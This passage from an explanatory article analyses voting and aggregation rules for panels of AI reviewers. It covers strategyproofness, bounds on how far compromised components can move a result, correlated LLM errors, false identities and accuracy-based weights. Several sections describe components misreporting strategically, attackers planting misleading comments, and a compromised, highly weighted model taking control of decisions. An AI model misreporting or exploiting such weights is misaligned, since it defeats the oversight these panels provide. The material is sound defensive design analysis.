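where *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>n</sub>* are the reports and α<sub>0</sub> ≤ … ≤ α<sub>n</sub> are the fixed votes. If the rule must return *x* whenever every component reports *x*, the lowest fixed vote has to be 0 and the highest 100. These two cancel out and leave *n* − 1 fixed votes, the number in the definition that *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) gives. With five components, the designer chooses four.

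| Four fixed votes | What the rule does | Result for 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | Takes the median report | 14 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | Takes the second-lowest report | 12 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | Takes the highest report | 18 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | Keeps 30 unless all five reports lie on the same side of it, then takes the report nearest to 30 | 18 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | Takes the "uniform median", with evenly spaced fixed votes | 18 |

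All these rules are strategyproof for the same reason as the median, since a fixed vote acts like a component that never changes its report. The harder half of the theorem is that there are no others. Let α<sub>k</sub> be the result of some strategyproof rule when *k* components report 100 and the rest report 0. Take any set of reports and suppose that the result, *y*, matches none of them.

1. Move a report that lies below *y* down to 0. If the result fell, a component with suitable single-peaked preferences would gain by misreporting 0. If it rose, a component whose favourite really is 0 would gain by making the original report. So the result stays at *y*.
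2. By the same argument, moving a report above *y* up to 100 leaves the result at *y*.
3. After all these moves, *k* components report 100 and the others 0, so *y* is α<sub>k</sub>.
4. In the formula, the *k* higher reports and the *n* − *k* higher fixed votes stand on one side of α<sub>k</sub>, and *n* votes stand on the other. So α<sub>k</sub> is the median.

A similar argument covers the case in which *y* equals one of the reports.

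Moulin also gave a formula for rules that treat components differently. The designer gives every group of components *G* a ceiling β<sub>G</sub>, which may not fall when the group gains members. The result is the highest level that some group can reach without exceeding its ceiling or the lowest report among its members:

$$F(r) = \max_{G}\,\min\left(\beta_G,\ \min_{i\in G} r_i\right).$$

The company could use this to give a safety reviewer, E, limited power to restrain the trial. Any group of three or more components has a ceiling of 100 if it includes E and 20 if it doesn't, and smaller groups have a ceiling of 0. If A to D report 50, 60, 70 and 80 and E reports 5, the result is 20. If E reports 65, the result is 65. E can hold the trial to 20 carts but cannot cancel it alone. No component gains by misreporting.

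### When every component games the mean

Suppose the company keeps the mean, accepts only reports from 0 to 100, and lets the components revise their reports until none can bring the mean closer to its favourite by changing its own report. Each component's best reply is *nt* − *S*, or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. With favourites of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, the first four components end up reporting 0 and the fifth reports 90. The mean is then 90 / 5 = 18, the fifth component's favourite. The other four cannot lower it because they cannot report less than 0.

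LeGrand and colleagues report proofs that such a resting point always exists and that, if there are several, all have the same mean. In one of their examples, three players prefer 25, 40 and 70. Sincere reports would average 45, but the players settle on reports of 0, 20 and 100, which average 40.

The warehouse result is also the median of the five true values and four fixed votes at 20, 40, 60 and 80. This follows from two inequalities that LeGrand and colleagues use. Let *v* be the mean at the resting point, *a* the number of components whose favourite is above *v*, and *b* the number whose favourite is at or above *v*.

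1. Every component with a favourite above *v* reports 100, because otherwise it would report more. So *v* is at least 20*a*.
2. Every component with a favourite below *v* reports 0, which leaves at most *b* components to contribute. So *v* is at most 20*b*.
3. By step 1, at most 4 − *a* of the fixed votes are above *v*. Adding the *a* true values makes at most four numbers above *v*.
4. By step 2, at most *b* − 1 of the fixed votes are below *v*. Adding the 5 − *b* true values makes at most four numbers below *v*.

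With nine numbers in total, *v* must be the fifth, which is their median. So when components game the mean, the result is the uniform median, one of Moulin's strategyproof rules.

Gaming can also lower the result. If the components prefer 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90, the sincere mean is 86. The one that prefers 82 reports 10 and the other four report 100, so the result is 410 / 5 = 82. In both cases, exaggerated reports pull the result towards the middle of the scale. The gap between the gamed result and the sincere mean can reach 25 points, but no more. For example, if two components prefer 50 and two prefer 100, the sincere mean is 75, but the first two report 0, the others report 100, and the result is 50. If the result is a fraction *v* of the scale, at most a fraction *v* of the components can prefer a higher value, so the sincere mean exceeds the result by at most *v*(1 − *v*), which is at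 most one quarter of the scale.

Whoever sets the permitted range also influences the result. When the components' true values run from 10 to 18 and each component misreports to pull the mean toward its own value, the mean is 18 on a scale of 0 to 100, 16 on a scale of 0 to 50, and 14 on a scale of 0 to 30. Sincere reports would give a mean of 14 on all three scales.

A designer can instead ask the components for their true values and return the uniform median directly. The result is the same as after gaming, but no component can gain by misreporting its value or waiting for the others' reports. Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only strategyproof rule that divides the scale in proportion when every report is at one end or the other, so that two reports of 100 and three of 0 give 40. The rule suits a panel whose values are spread across the scale. For the warehouse trial, where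 all five values lie near the bottom, the ordinary median of 14 is a better summary than the uniform median of 18.

### How far compromised reports can move the result

Under the median, the component that prefers 10 carts would never choose to report 100, because this raises the result. An attacker who controls that component might report 100 anyway, which would make the reports 12, 14, 16, 18 and 100 and move the median from 14 to 16.

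The next table also includes the trimmed mean, which discards the *b* lowest and *b* highest reports and averages the rest. Here *b* is 1.

| Components that report 100 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Uniform median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| The one at 10 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Those at 10 and 12 | 49.6 | 44.7 | 18 | 40 |
| Those at 10, 12 and 14 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 100 | 60 |

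For an odd number of components *n*, let *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 be the middle position. If *f* components are compromised, the median lies between the (*m* − *f*)th and the *m*th smallest honest report. In a panel of five, one attacker can move the median only between the second and third of the four honest reports, while two attackers can move it anywhere within the range of the three honest ones. Once *f* reaches *m*, the attacker holds a majority and can set the median to any number.

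The trimmed mean's guarantee ends sooner. A counting argument in *Phocas* (2018), a paper on training models with unreliable machines, shows that if *f* is no greater than *b*, the *i*th report left after trimming lies between the (*b* − *f* + *i*)th and the (*b* + *i*)th smallest honest report. Once *f* exceeds *b*, an extreme report can remain in the average, as happens in the table with two attackers. The trimmed mean isn't strategyproof either, because the component that prefers 12 can lower the result from 14 to 13.3 by reporting 0.

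These bounds restrict where the result falls among the honest reports, but even one attacker can move it a long way if those reports are far apart. Suppose the honest reports are 10, 12, 14, 60 and 62, and an attacker makes the component at 12 report 100. The median jumps from 14 to 60, while the mean rises by only 17.6. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a bound that grows with the spread of the honest reports for the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median. The squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most a constant times the honest reports' average squared distance from that average.

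When errors in one direction are worse, the company can use a different position in the order. The *p*th-lowest report cannot exceed every honest report if *p* is at most *n* − *f*, and cannot fall below every honest report if *p* is greater than *f*. A safe quota must meet the same two conditions. If too many carts would be dangerous, the company could take the second-lowest of the five reports. An attacker would then need to control four components to push the result above every honest report, but only two to reduce the trial to zero.

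### What resistance costs in accuracy

The median uses mostly the order of the reports, so it discards some of the information that the mean uses. If five components make independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the median's typical error is about 20% larger than the mean's, and the trimmed mean's is about 7% larger. The trimmed mean is therefore a reasonable middle choice for a company that expects at most one compromised component and no strategic ones.

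Dietrich and List prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for the median. It becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided the members err independently and each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. A group with a shared bias fails to meet the second condition. If every component tends to report too high a number, the median will also be too high, though a designer who knows the size of the bias can compensate by selecting a number ranked below the median.

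Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, use "robust" in a different sense. They assume that all reports are truthful and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. Each expert reports the median of its own beliefs about an unknown quantity on a bounded scale. If extra information has diminishing returns, the best rule gives the average report a weight of 1/*n* and the midpoint of the scale the remaining weight. For five estimates that average 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, the result is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 50 = 42.8. Few users would accept such a large correction, and the rule still rewards exaggeration because it starts from an average. But it does limit an attacker, because one report out of five can move the result by at most 4 points.

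### Ranges and probabilities

Some components report a range, such as "between 10 and 20 carts". Miller (2026) shows in *The Limits of Tolerance* that every strategyproof rule that treats components alike must combine the lower ends and the upper ends separately, each with a rule of Moulin's type. This rules out averaging the ends. From the ranges 1–6, 2–3 and 4–5, taking the median of each end gives 2–5. A majority vote on each point would instead approve 2–3 and 4–5, with a gap between them. One use Miller names is checking whether a language model's answers fall within a range that people find acceptable.

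The probability of a single event is a number between 0 and 1, so the median and Moulin's other rules apply without change. The probabilities of a full set of alternative outcomes are harder to combine because they must add up to 1. For example, three reviewers might estimate the chances that the trial will lead to no collision, a minor one or a serious one.

| Reviewer or rule | None | Minor | Serious |
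|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second reviewer | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Third reviewer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Median of each column | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Medians rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Cumulative medians | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Moving fixed votes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The medians add up to only 0.7. Rescaling them corrects the total but again lets a reviewer gain by misreporting. If the third reviewer reports 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the rescaled result becomes 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The differences between this result and the reviewer's true judgement add up to 0.67 across the three outcomes, compared with 0.71 if it reports truthfully.

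Laraki and Varloot solve the problem for outcomes with a natural order, such as increasing severity. Their method takes the median of the cumulative probabilities. The reviewers' probabilities of no collision are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, with a median of 0.3. Their probabilities of at most a minor collision are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, with a median of 0.9. Subtracting gives the group a probability of 0.3 for no collision, 0.6 for a minor one and 0.1 for a serious one. Probabilities calculated this way always add up to 1. No reviewer can misreport to bring the group's probability of crossing any threshold closer to the reviewer's own estimate. The method therefore suits decisions such as "cancel the trial if the chance of a serious collision exceeds 5%", even if the reviewers don't know the threshold in advance.

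For outcomes without a natural order, *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes rules in which the designer's extra votes move instead of staying fixed. The designer adds the same *n* + 1 extra votes to the reports on every outcome. For three reviewers, these could be 0, *t*, 2*t* and 3*t*, each capped at 1. As *t* rises from zero, the medians rise too, and the process stops when they add up to 1. In the example, this happens at *t* = 1/3.

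Such a rule is strategyproof if each component's dissatisfaction is the sum of the absolute differences between the result and its truthful report. Suppose a component misreports while the extra votes stay where they were. Each median that changes moves away from the component's true value, which raises its dissatisfaction by some total, *D*. The medians may no longer add up to 1, but the shortfall or excess is at most *D*. When the extra votes move to correct it, all the medians shift in the same direction by that amount in total. The correction can therefore reduce the component's dissatisfaction by at most *D*, so the component gains nothing by misreporting.

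The result can still look odd. In the example, the rule puts the chance of a serious collision at one third, although two of the three reviewers put it at 10%. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, measure this problem by the greatest possible distance between a rule's result and the mean. With two outcomes, the uniform median has the smallest such distance of any strategyproof rule. With three, they propose a rule that is almost the best of those with moving votes. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) shows that there are also strategyproof rules without moving votes. All these results depend on the assumption about absolute differences. Laraki and Varloot note that if components may have a much wider range of preferences over the probabilities, only a dictatorship is strategyproof.

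If a computer strategically adjusts the components' recommendations for them before taking the mean, a component cannot gain by misreporting a single number, but it sometimes can by misreporting a set of shares. LeGrand and colleagues simulated a million decisions for each of 20 combinations of group size and number of shares, with one participant trying a random misreport in each decision. Between 2% and 7% of these attempts brought the result closer to the participant's ideal in straight-line distance. None brought one share closer without pushing another further away.

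### Several numbers at once

If each component of a panel reports a speed limit and a minimum distance from people, and any combination of the two is possible, the company can take the median of each. The result may be a combination that no component proposed. This method is strategyproof if each component's preferences about speed do not depend on the distance, and its preferences about distance do not depend on the speed. But a component that accepts higher speeds only at longer distances may gain by misreporting one of the two.

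The geometric median treats each report as a single point and selects the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare it to a point that every component pulls towards its own report with equal force. If fewer than half of the components are compromised, they cannot move the median arbitrarily far from the honest reports. With the mean, one component that can report any numbers can move the result to any point.

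Ordinary exaggeration doesn't work against the geometric median. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a report straight away from the result leaves the result unchanged, because the report still pulls in the same direction. A component can gain only by changing the direction of its pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three components, one of which is so far to the right that its pull always points right. Three equal pulls balance only when they are 120 degrees apart, so with the other two reports fixed, the third component can move the result only along a straight line. If it reports sincerely, the result stops where its target lies at 60 degrees to that line. A false report can move the result to the point on the line nearest the target, where the angle is 90 degrees. The sincere result is about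 1.15 times as far from the target as that point.

In other arrangements the possible gain has no upper limit. The worst cases arise when the other reports lie almost along a line and the component's target is in a particular place, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect strong incentives to misreport to be rare in practice. They also prove that with enough components, whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution, the gain is very likely to stay below a factor that depends on the distribution. That result gives little assurance for a panel of five, especially if several members run the same model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking some dimensions before computing the geometric median, to weaken the pull along those where the components disagree most. A designer has to choose the scale of each dimension anyway, since changing the units from metres to centimetres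 can change the result.

### Linked quantities

Another problem arises when one reported quantity depends on others. Dietrich and List illustrate it with three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All three agree that GDP is the product of the other two quantities.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
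|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's estimates are consistent with one another, but taking the group's medians or means makes them inconsistent. The median estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The mean estimates imply 3,090 billion, but the mean GDP estimate is 3,016 billion. Majority votes on linked yes-or-no questions can contradict one another in the same way.

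Dietrich and List define manipulation separately for each quantity. A component can manipulate the group's value for GDP if that value differs from its own sincere estimate and it can move the value toward that estimate by misreporting any quantity, including productivity or employment. The definition also counts moves that overshoot the component's estimate, so it needs no assumption about how the component weighs one error against another.

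Their Theorem 2 concerns rules that accept every combination of consistent reports. Such a rule can be free of manipulation only if it meets two conditions:

- *Issuewise independence:* the group's value for a quantity depends only on the reports about that quantity. Otherwise, some component could influence GDP by misreporting employment.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity:* if a component changes its report to match the group's result, the result stays the same. The mean violates this. If half the components report 10 and half report 20, the mean is 15, but it changes when one of them switches from 10 to 15.

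The median of each quantity meets both conditions, and Dietrich and List show that it cannot be manipulated. The price is the inconsistency in the table. Theorem 3 says that no better rule can avoid this price. It applies whenever three or more values can contradict one another although any smaller selection of them would be consistent, as with productivity, employment and GDP. In such cases, no rule that is free of manipulation can do all of the following:

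- accept every combination of consistent reports;
- always return a consistent result;
- treat all components alike;
- decide between two camps, each united behind one set of values, without favouring either set for its content.

Dietrich and List consider these four requirements hard to drop in general, but a designer may be able to relax one. If the designer gave up equal treatment and let one component decide, the results would be consistent and no other component could manipulate them, but an attacker would need to compromise only that one component.

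Another option is to accept reports only when the components can be put in a single order, with each component's estimates at least as high as the previous one's on every quantity. The same component is then in the middle on every quantity, so taking the medians gives that component's estimates, which are consistent with each other. The experts in the table can't be ordered this way because Expert 2 has the lowest productivity and the highest employment. A compromised component could also deliberately submit estimates that prevent such an order, so the company would need a fallback rule.

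The more practical option gives up issuewise independence. The company selects some quantities as premises, takes the median of each, and calculates the rest. If productivity and employment are the premises, GDP is 106,000 × 26 million = 2,756 billion euros. The result is always consistent, and no component can bring a premise closer to its own estimate by misreporting it. But a component that cares mainly about GDP can still manipulate the calculated value. Expert 1, who believes that GDP will be 2,900 billion, can report 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million. This becomes the median for employment and raises the calculated GDP to about 2,900 billion, but it also moves the employment figure further from Expert 1's own estimate.

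The choice of premises also affects the result, which gives the person who makes it some control over the decision.

| Premises | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Productivity and GDP | 106 | 27.4 | 2,900 |
| Employment and GDP | 111.5 | 26 | 2,900 |

Dietrich and List see less of a problem where some quantities clearly depend on others. In the warehouse trial, the company sets the numbers of carts and days, which determine the total cart-days. It can ask the components about the first two and calculate the third, although a component whose objective depends only on total cart-days may still have a reason to misreport both.

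## Who is counted, with what weight, and which options are listed

Strategyproofness and safe quotas take the panel, the weights and the list of options as given. Someone who can change any of these can steer the decision even if every component reports sincerely.

### Copies of one model

Suppose the warehouse company's five reviewers are three copies of one model and one copy each of two others, and they vote on whether to release the new steering software. If the three copies always agree, they form a majority, and the other two models' votes never change the result. If each model is right 70% of the time, so is the panel. Removing two of the copies would raise the panel's accuracy to 78%, provided the three remaining models err independently.

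The three copies have just as much power under the median, because their shared number is always the middle report. Under the mean they have three-fifths of the weight, and under the random ballot they win 60% of the draws. Under Borda, the other two systems sometimes win. With four options, if the copies rank *x* first and *y* second while the others rank *y* first and *x* last, *y* beats *x* by 12 points to 9.

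Copies of one model also weaken a safe quota. A panel of five can tolerate two compromised components, but if three of the five are copies, a planted comment that misleads one will probably mislead all three. When the company estimates how many components an attacker could control, it should count distinct models rather than running instances.

### The effective number of voters

Different models can also err together, though less completely than copies. The correlation between two components' errors, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Suppose all *n* components are right with probability *p* and every pair has the same correlation. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of components that are right:

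$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

For *m* independent components, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Five components whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent components. Adding more components with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. If each component is right 70% of the time, then at this correlation, when one errs, a given other component also errs in 72% of cases, compared with 30% if their errors were independent.

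The formula can mislead when some pairs of models are much more alike than others. In the panel with three copies and two independent models, the average correlation is 0.3, which gives an effective number of 2.3. That number is correct when the rule averages the reports. Under a majority vote, however, the panel is equivalent to exactly one voter, because the three copies always form a majority.

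The effective number also does not translate directly into accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains however many components vote. Each component has a hidden score, made up of a part that all components share and a part of its own, and it errs when the score falls below a threshold. If each component has accuracy α, the hidden scores have correlation *r*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the majority's error rate approaches

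$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{r}}\right).$$

For α = 0.7 and *r* = 0.6, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.39, the limit is 25%. An unlimited number of such components would be right 75% of the time, only five percentage points more often than a single component.

### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a benchmark run at Stanford, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

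Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would affect human voters too. Whatever the cause, a wrong answer often wins a plurality when errors concentrate on it, but rarely when they are spread over several answers.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A buyer could put two such models on a panel without realising that they behave much like copies.

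Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models in a way that accounts for their accuracy and the probabilities they give to each answer. The similarity of two models is (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *c* is their observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

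In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) directly calculated how many independent voters a panel of AI models was worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the nine models together were worth 2.18 independent voters. Five of them alone were worth 1.96. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

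Other panels have similar figures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, obtained 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes from 32 models on the same kind of task. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check labels for online products, 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports about 1.6 for five models, close to the result of the worked example above. The paper's calculation uses the spread of the models' answers, so agreement on correct answers probably lowers the figure too.

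Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, so 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. The models tended to err in the same direction, and neither the mean nor the median can remove that shared error.

Mistakes in the answer key could make models look more alike than they are, because every model that answers correctly would seem to make the same error. But in the study of numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average shared error by only about 5%. Kohli's sentence pairs are often ambiguous, but the effective number was still 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found has continued,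 newer models err together more often.

### Choosing a less similar panel

Buying from several developers sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models failed on the same difficult cases. A company therefore has to measure correlation on its own cases, which requires correct answers for them.

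Li and colleagues tested another way of choosing panel members. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th to 32nd. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the models they removed mostly made the same judgements as others on the panel.

When panel members are correlated, it may also be better to use a single model than a panel. On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best model scored 90.5%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of three-model panels. In *SynthAVE*, however, the panel beat every individual judge.

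These comparisons favour the single model in two ways. The researchers needed the correct answers to know which model was best, and they did not test an attack. If a company relies on one model, an attacker needs to compromise only one system.

### What copies can add

Copies can be useful when they do different work. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when combining copies of one model yields an output that no single prompt could produce. They describe an output by how much it contains of various qualities, some of them unwanted. Prompts can ask only for broad features, and some combinations of qualities are beyond the model's abilities. Combining outputs can help in three ways:

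- *Going beyond the model's abilities.* Suppose the model cannot give useful content without adding one of two kinds of error. If two copies add different kinds, the overlap of their answers contains only the useful content.
- *Joining narrow outputs.* One copy covers one topic and another covers a second, where a single prompt for both would lead the model to a third topic that partly fits each.
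- *Moving away from a limit.* Suppose the prompt rewards filler, and the model can produce filler only with some useful content attached. Each copy includes the bare minimum of useful content, and the overlap of two copies with different filler leaves only that content.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs adds nothing if the method does none of these things, however good or bad the prompts are. The first is always enough to produce something new, but the other two sometimes are not.

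A vote that selects one copy's answer fails this test because a single prompt has already produced the winning answer. Voting can still make a good answer more reliable if the copies' errors vary from run to run. The theory omits this benefit because it assumes that each prompt always produces the same output.

In a small experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for lists of academic papers, using one prompt for theoretical computer science and another for economics. The combined list was 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest list from any single prompt using the same broad topics had 74% and 0%, respectively. But a single prompt that named the two narrower topics produced an even balance, so in this case combining the copies' lists made up for a vague prompt.

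The same division of work could suit the warehouse company, which could ask one copy to look for braking faults and another for sensor faults, then combine their lists. A compromised copy could then add any false alarm but could not hide what the other copy finds. If the company instead kept only the faults that both copies report, a compromised copy could hide any fault by not reporting it.

### Adding false identities

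A company knows which systems are on its own panel, but the operator of an open service, where anyone can register a reviewer, may not know how many reviewers belong to the same owner. Strategyproofness does not prevent an owner from gaining influence by registering more reviewers. In the trial where five components wanted 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 carts, the one that preferred 18 could register four more reviewers that also report 18. The median of the nine reports would then be 18 instead of 14.

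The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer identified in 2008 all the rules that withstand this kind of manipulation while treating all voters alike and all options alike. Under these rules, no voter ever gains by casting extra ballots under false names or by staying away. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, restate his result. Every such rule works as follows, for some probability *p* that the designer chooses:

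1. With probability *p*, pick one of the options at random.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, choose it. If they disagree, toss a coin.

The drawback is that the decision becomes nearly random. In the original warehouse case, the five reviewers disagree about every pair of plans, so "full", "staged" and "hold" each win with probability one third, whatever *p* is. Even a plan that everyone ranks first wins at most two-thirds of the time.

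Bonifacio and Fioravanti show why rules without chance cannot do better. A component must not gain by submitting its ballot twice. But the second ballot could also come from a genuine component with the same ranking, which must not lose by voting. The extra ballot therefore cannot change the result, so the rule can use only which rankings were submitted, not how many components submitted each one. A single component that prefers *x* to *y* then counts for as much as 99 that prefer *y*, and the rule can settle the disagreement only by favouring one option in advance.

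For a yes-or-no decision, a rule that favours one option may be acceptable. The company could release the software only if every reviewer votes yes, or whenever at least one does. Under either rule, extra copies of an existing vote do not change the result, but an outsider who registers a single reviewer can block every release under the first rule and force every release under the second. Verifying who owns each reviewer and counting each model once is better where possible.

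### Weights earned by past accuracy

A company can give more weight to components with better records. For example, each component might start with a weight of 1 and lose 20% of its current weight for every error. The option with the most total weight behind it wins.

For a yes-or-no choice, this rule has an attractive guarantee. Whenever the panel is wrong, at least half the total weight is on the wrong side and shrinks by a fifth, so the total falls by at least 10%. If the best component makes *m* errors, the total can never fall below 0.8<sup>*m*</sup>. With five components, the number of panel errors *M* must therefore satisfy

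$$5 \times 0.9^{M} \ge 0.8^{m}.$$

If one component never errs, the panel errs at most 15 times, however bad the other four are. This bound holds even if the components' errors are correlated.

The same rule can give one component control. Suppose A stays accurate through the cases that set the weights, while the other four make ten errors each. Their weights fall to 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 0.107 each, and A's share of the total is

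$$\frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 0.107} \approx 70\%.$$

A now decides every vote alone. It reached that point when each of the others had made seven errors, which gave it 54% of the weight. If A is compromised and starts to vote for the wrong answer, it wins four times before its weight falls below that of the other four combined. This assumes that the company discovers each error before the next vote. If a steering fault takes months to cause a collision, A keeps its weight and control until then, and the panel can make more errors than the guarantee allows. Even if the company discovers every error immediately, the guarantee limits the number of errors but not the harm they do, and an attacker may need only four releases of dangerous software.

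An attacker can also damage the other systems' track records, for example by planting misleading comments in the files they review. A system with a poor record may be able to re-register under a new name and return to a weight of 1. Starting newcomers at a low weight prevents this but delays the benefit of adding a better model.

Whoever grades the cases also has influence. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every grader tended to favour models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If such grades set the weights, models that resemble the grader gain influence over the decision.

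Weighting may improve accuracy too little to justify these risks. When Kohli weighted nine judges by their accuracy on labelled cases, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2% on one dataset and did not improve on three others. Weighting helps more when one component is much better than the rest.

### Caps, decay and stakes

A cap limits the share of the total weight that one component can hold. Suppose component A is right 95% of the time, four other components are each right 60% of the time, and all five err independently. The four split the weight A does not hold equally.

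| A's share of the weight | Panel accuracy if A is honest | Panel accuracy if A always votes for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0% |
| 40% | 93% | 13% |
| 30% | 80% | 48% |

If A's share is capped at 40%, A wins when at least one other component agrees with it and loses only when the other four all vote together against it. This cap lowers accuracy by two percentage points and gives limited protection, since four weak components are rarely all correct at once. If the cap is below one third, A needs two other components to agree with it, so the result is the same as with equal votes. The lower cap removes most of the danger, but also the benefit of A's better record.

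With decay, old errors gradually stop counting. If the weights depend only on the last 20 cases and each of the other four errs in two of them, A's share is 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.64), or 28%, however long its perfect record is. But a compromised component can vote for one bad release, behave well for 20 cases and recover its full weight. The estimates are also less reliable because they draw on fewer cases.

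A third method sets the penalty according to the stakes. An error in a case with stake *s* could multiply a component's weight by 0.8<sup>*s*</sup>. If each of the four others made its ten errors in trivial cases with a stake of 0.1, each would keep a weight of 0.8, and A would hold only 24% of the total. A component could therefore no longer gain control by being right in trivial cases. An error in a case with a stake of 10 would cut a component's weight by 89% at once, instead of leaving it in control for several more votes.

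However, someone must set the stakes in advance, which gives that person a new way to steer the weights. High-stakes cases are also rare, so a component's weight may depend on two or three of them. And the penalty still comes after the damage. The company can keep the weights for routine cases and return to equal votes with a quota for decisions that could injure someone.

### Near-duplicates on the list of options

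Whoever writes the list of options can change the result by adding slight variations of an existing option. Suppose three of the five reviewers prefer a staged release and two prefer to hold. If those are the only two options, "staged" wins three votes to two. A manager who wants "hold" replaces "staged" with three versions, each starting in a different hall of the warehouse. If the three reviewers who prefer a staged release each favor a different hall, each version gets one vote and "hold" wins a plurality with two, although three of the five reviewers rank it last.

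Under Borda, duplicates help the option they resemble. Suppose three components prefer *x* to *y* and two prefer *y* to *x*, so *x* wins. If someone adds *y′*, which every component ranks just below *y*, then *y* wins with 7 points to 6 for *x*.

| Options on the list | *x* | *y* | *y′* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | 3 | 2 | not listed | *x* |
| *x*, *y*, *y′* | 6 | 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 | *y* |

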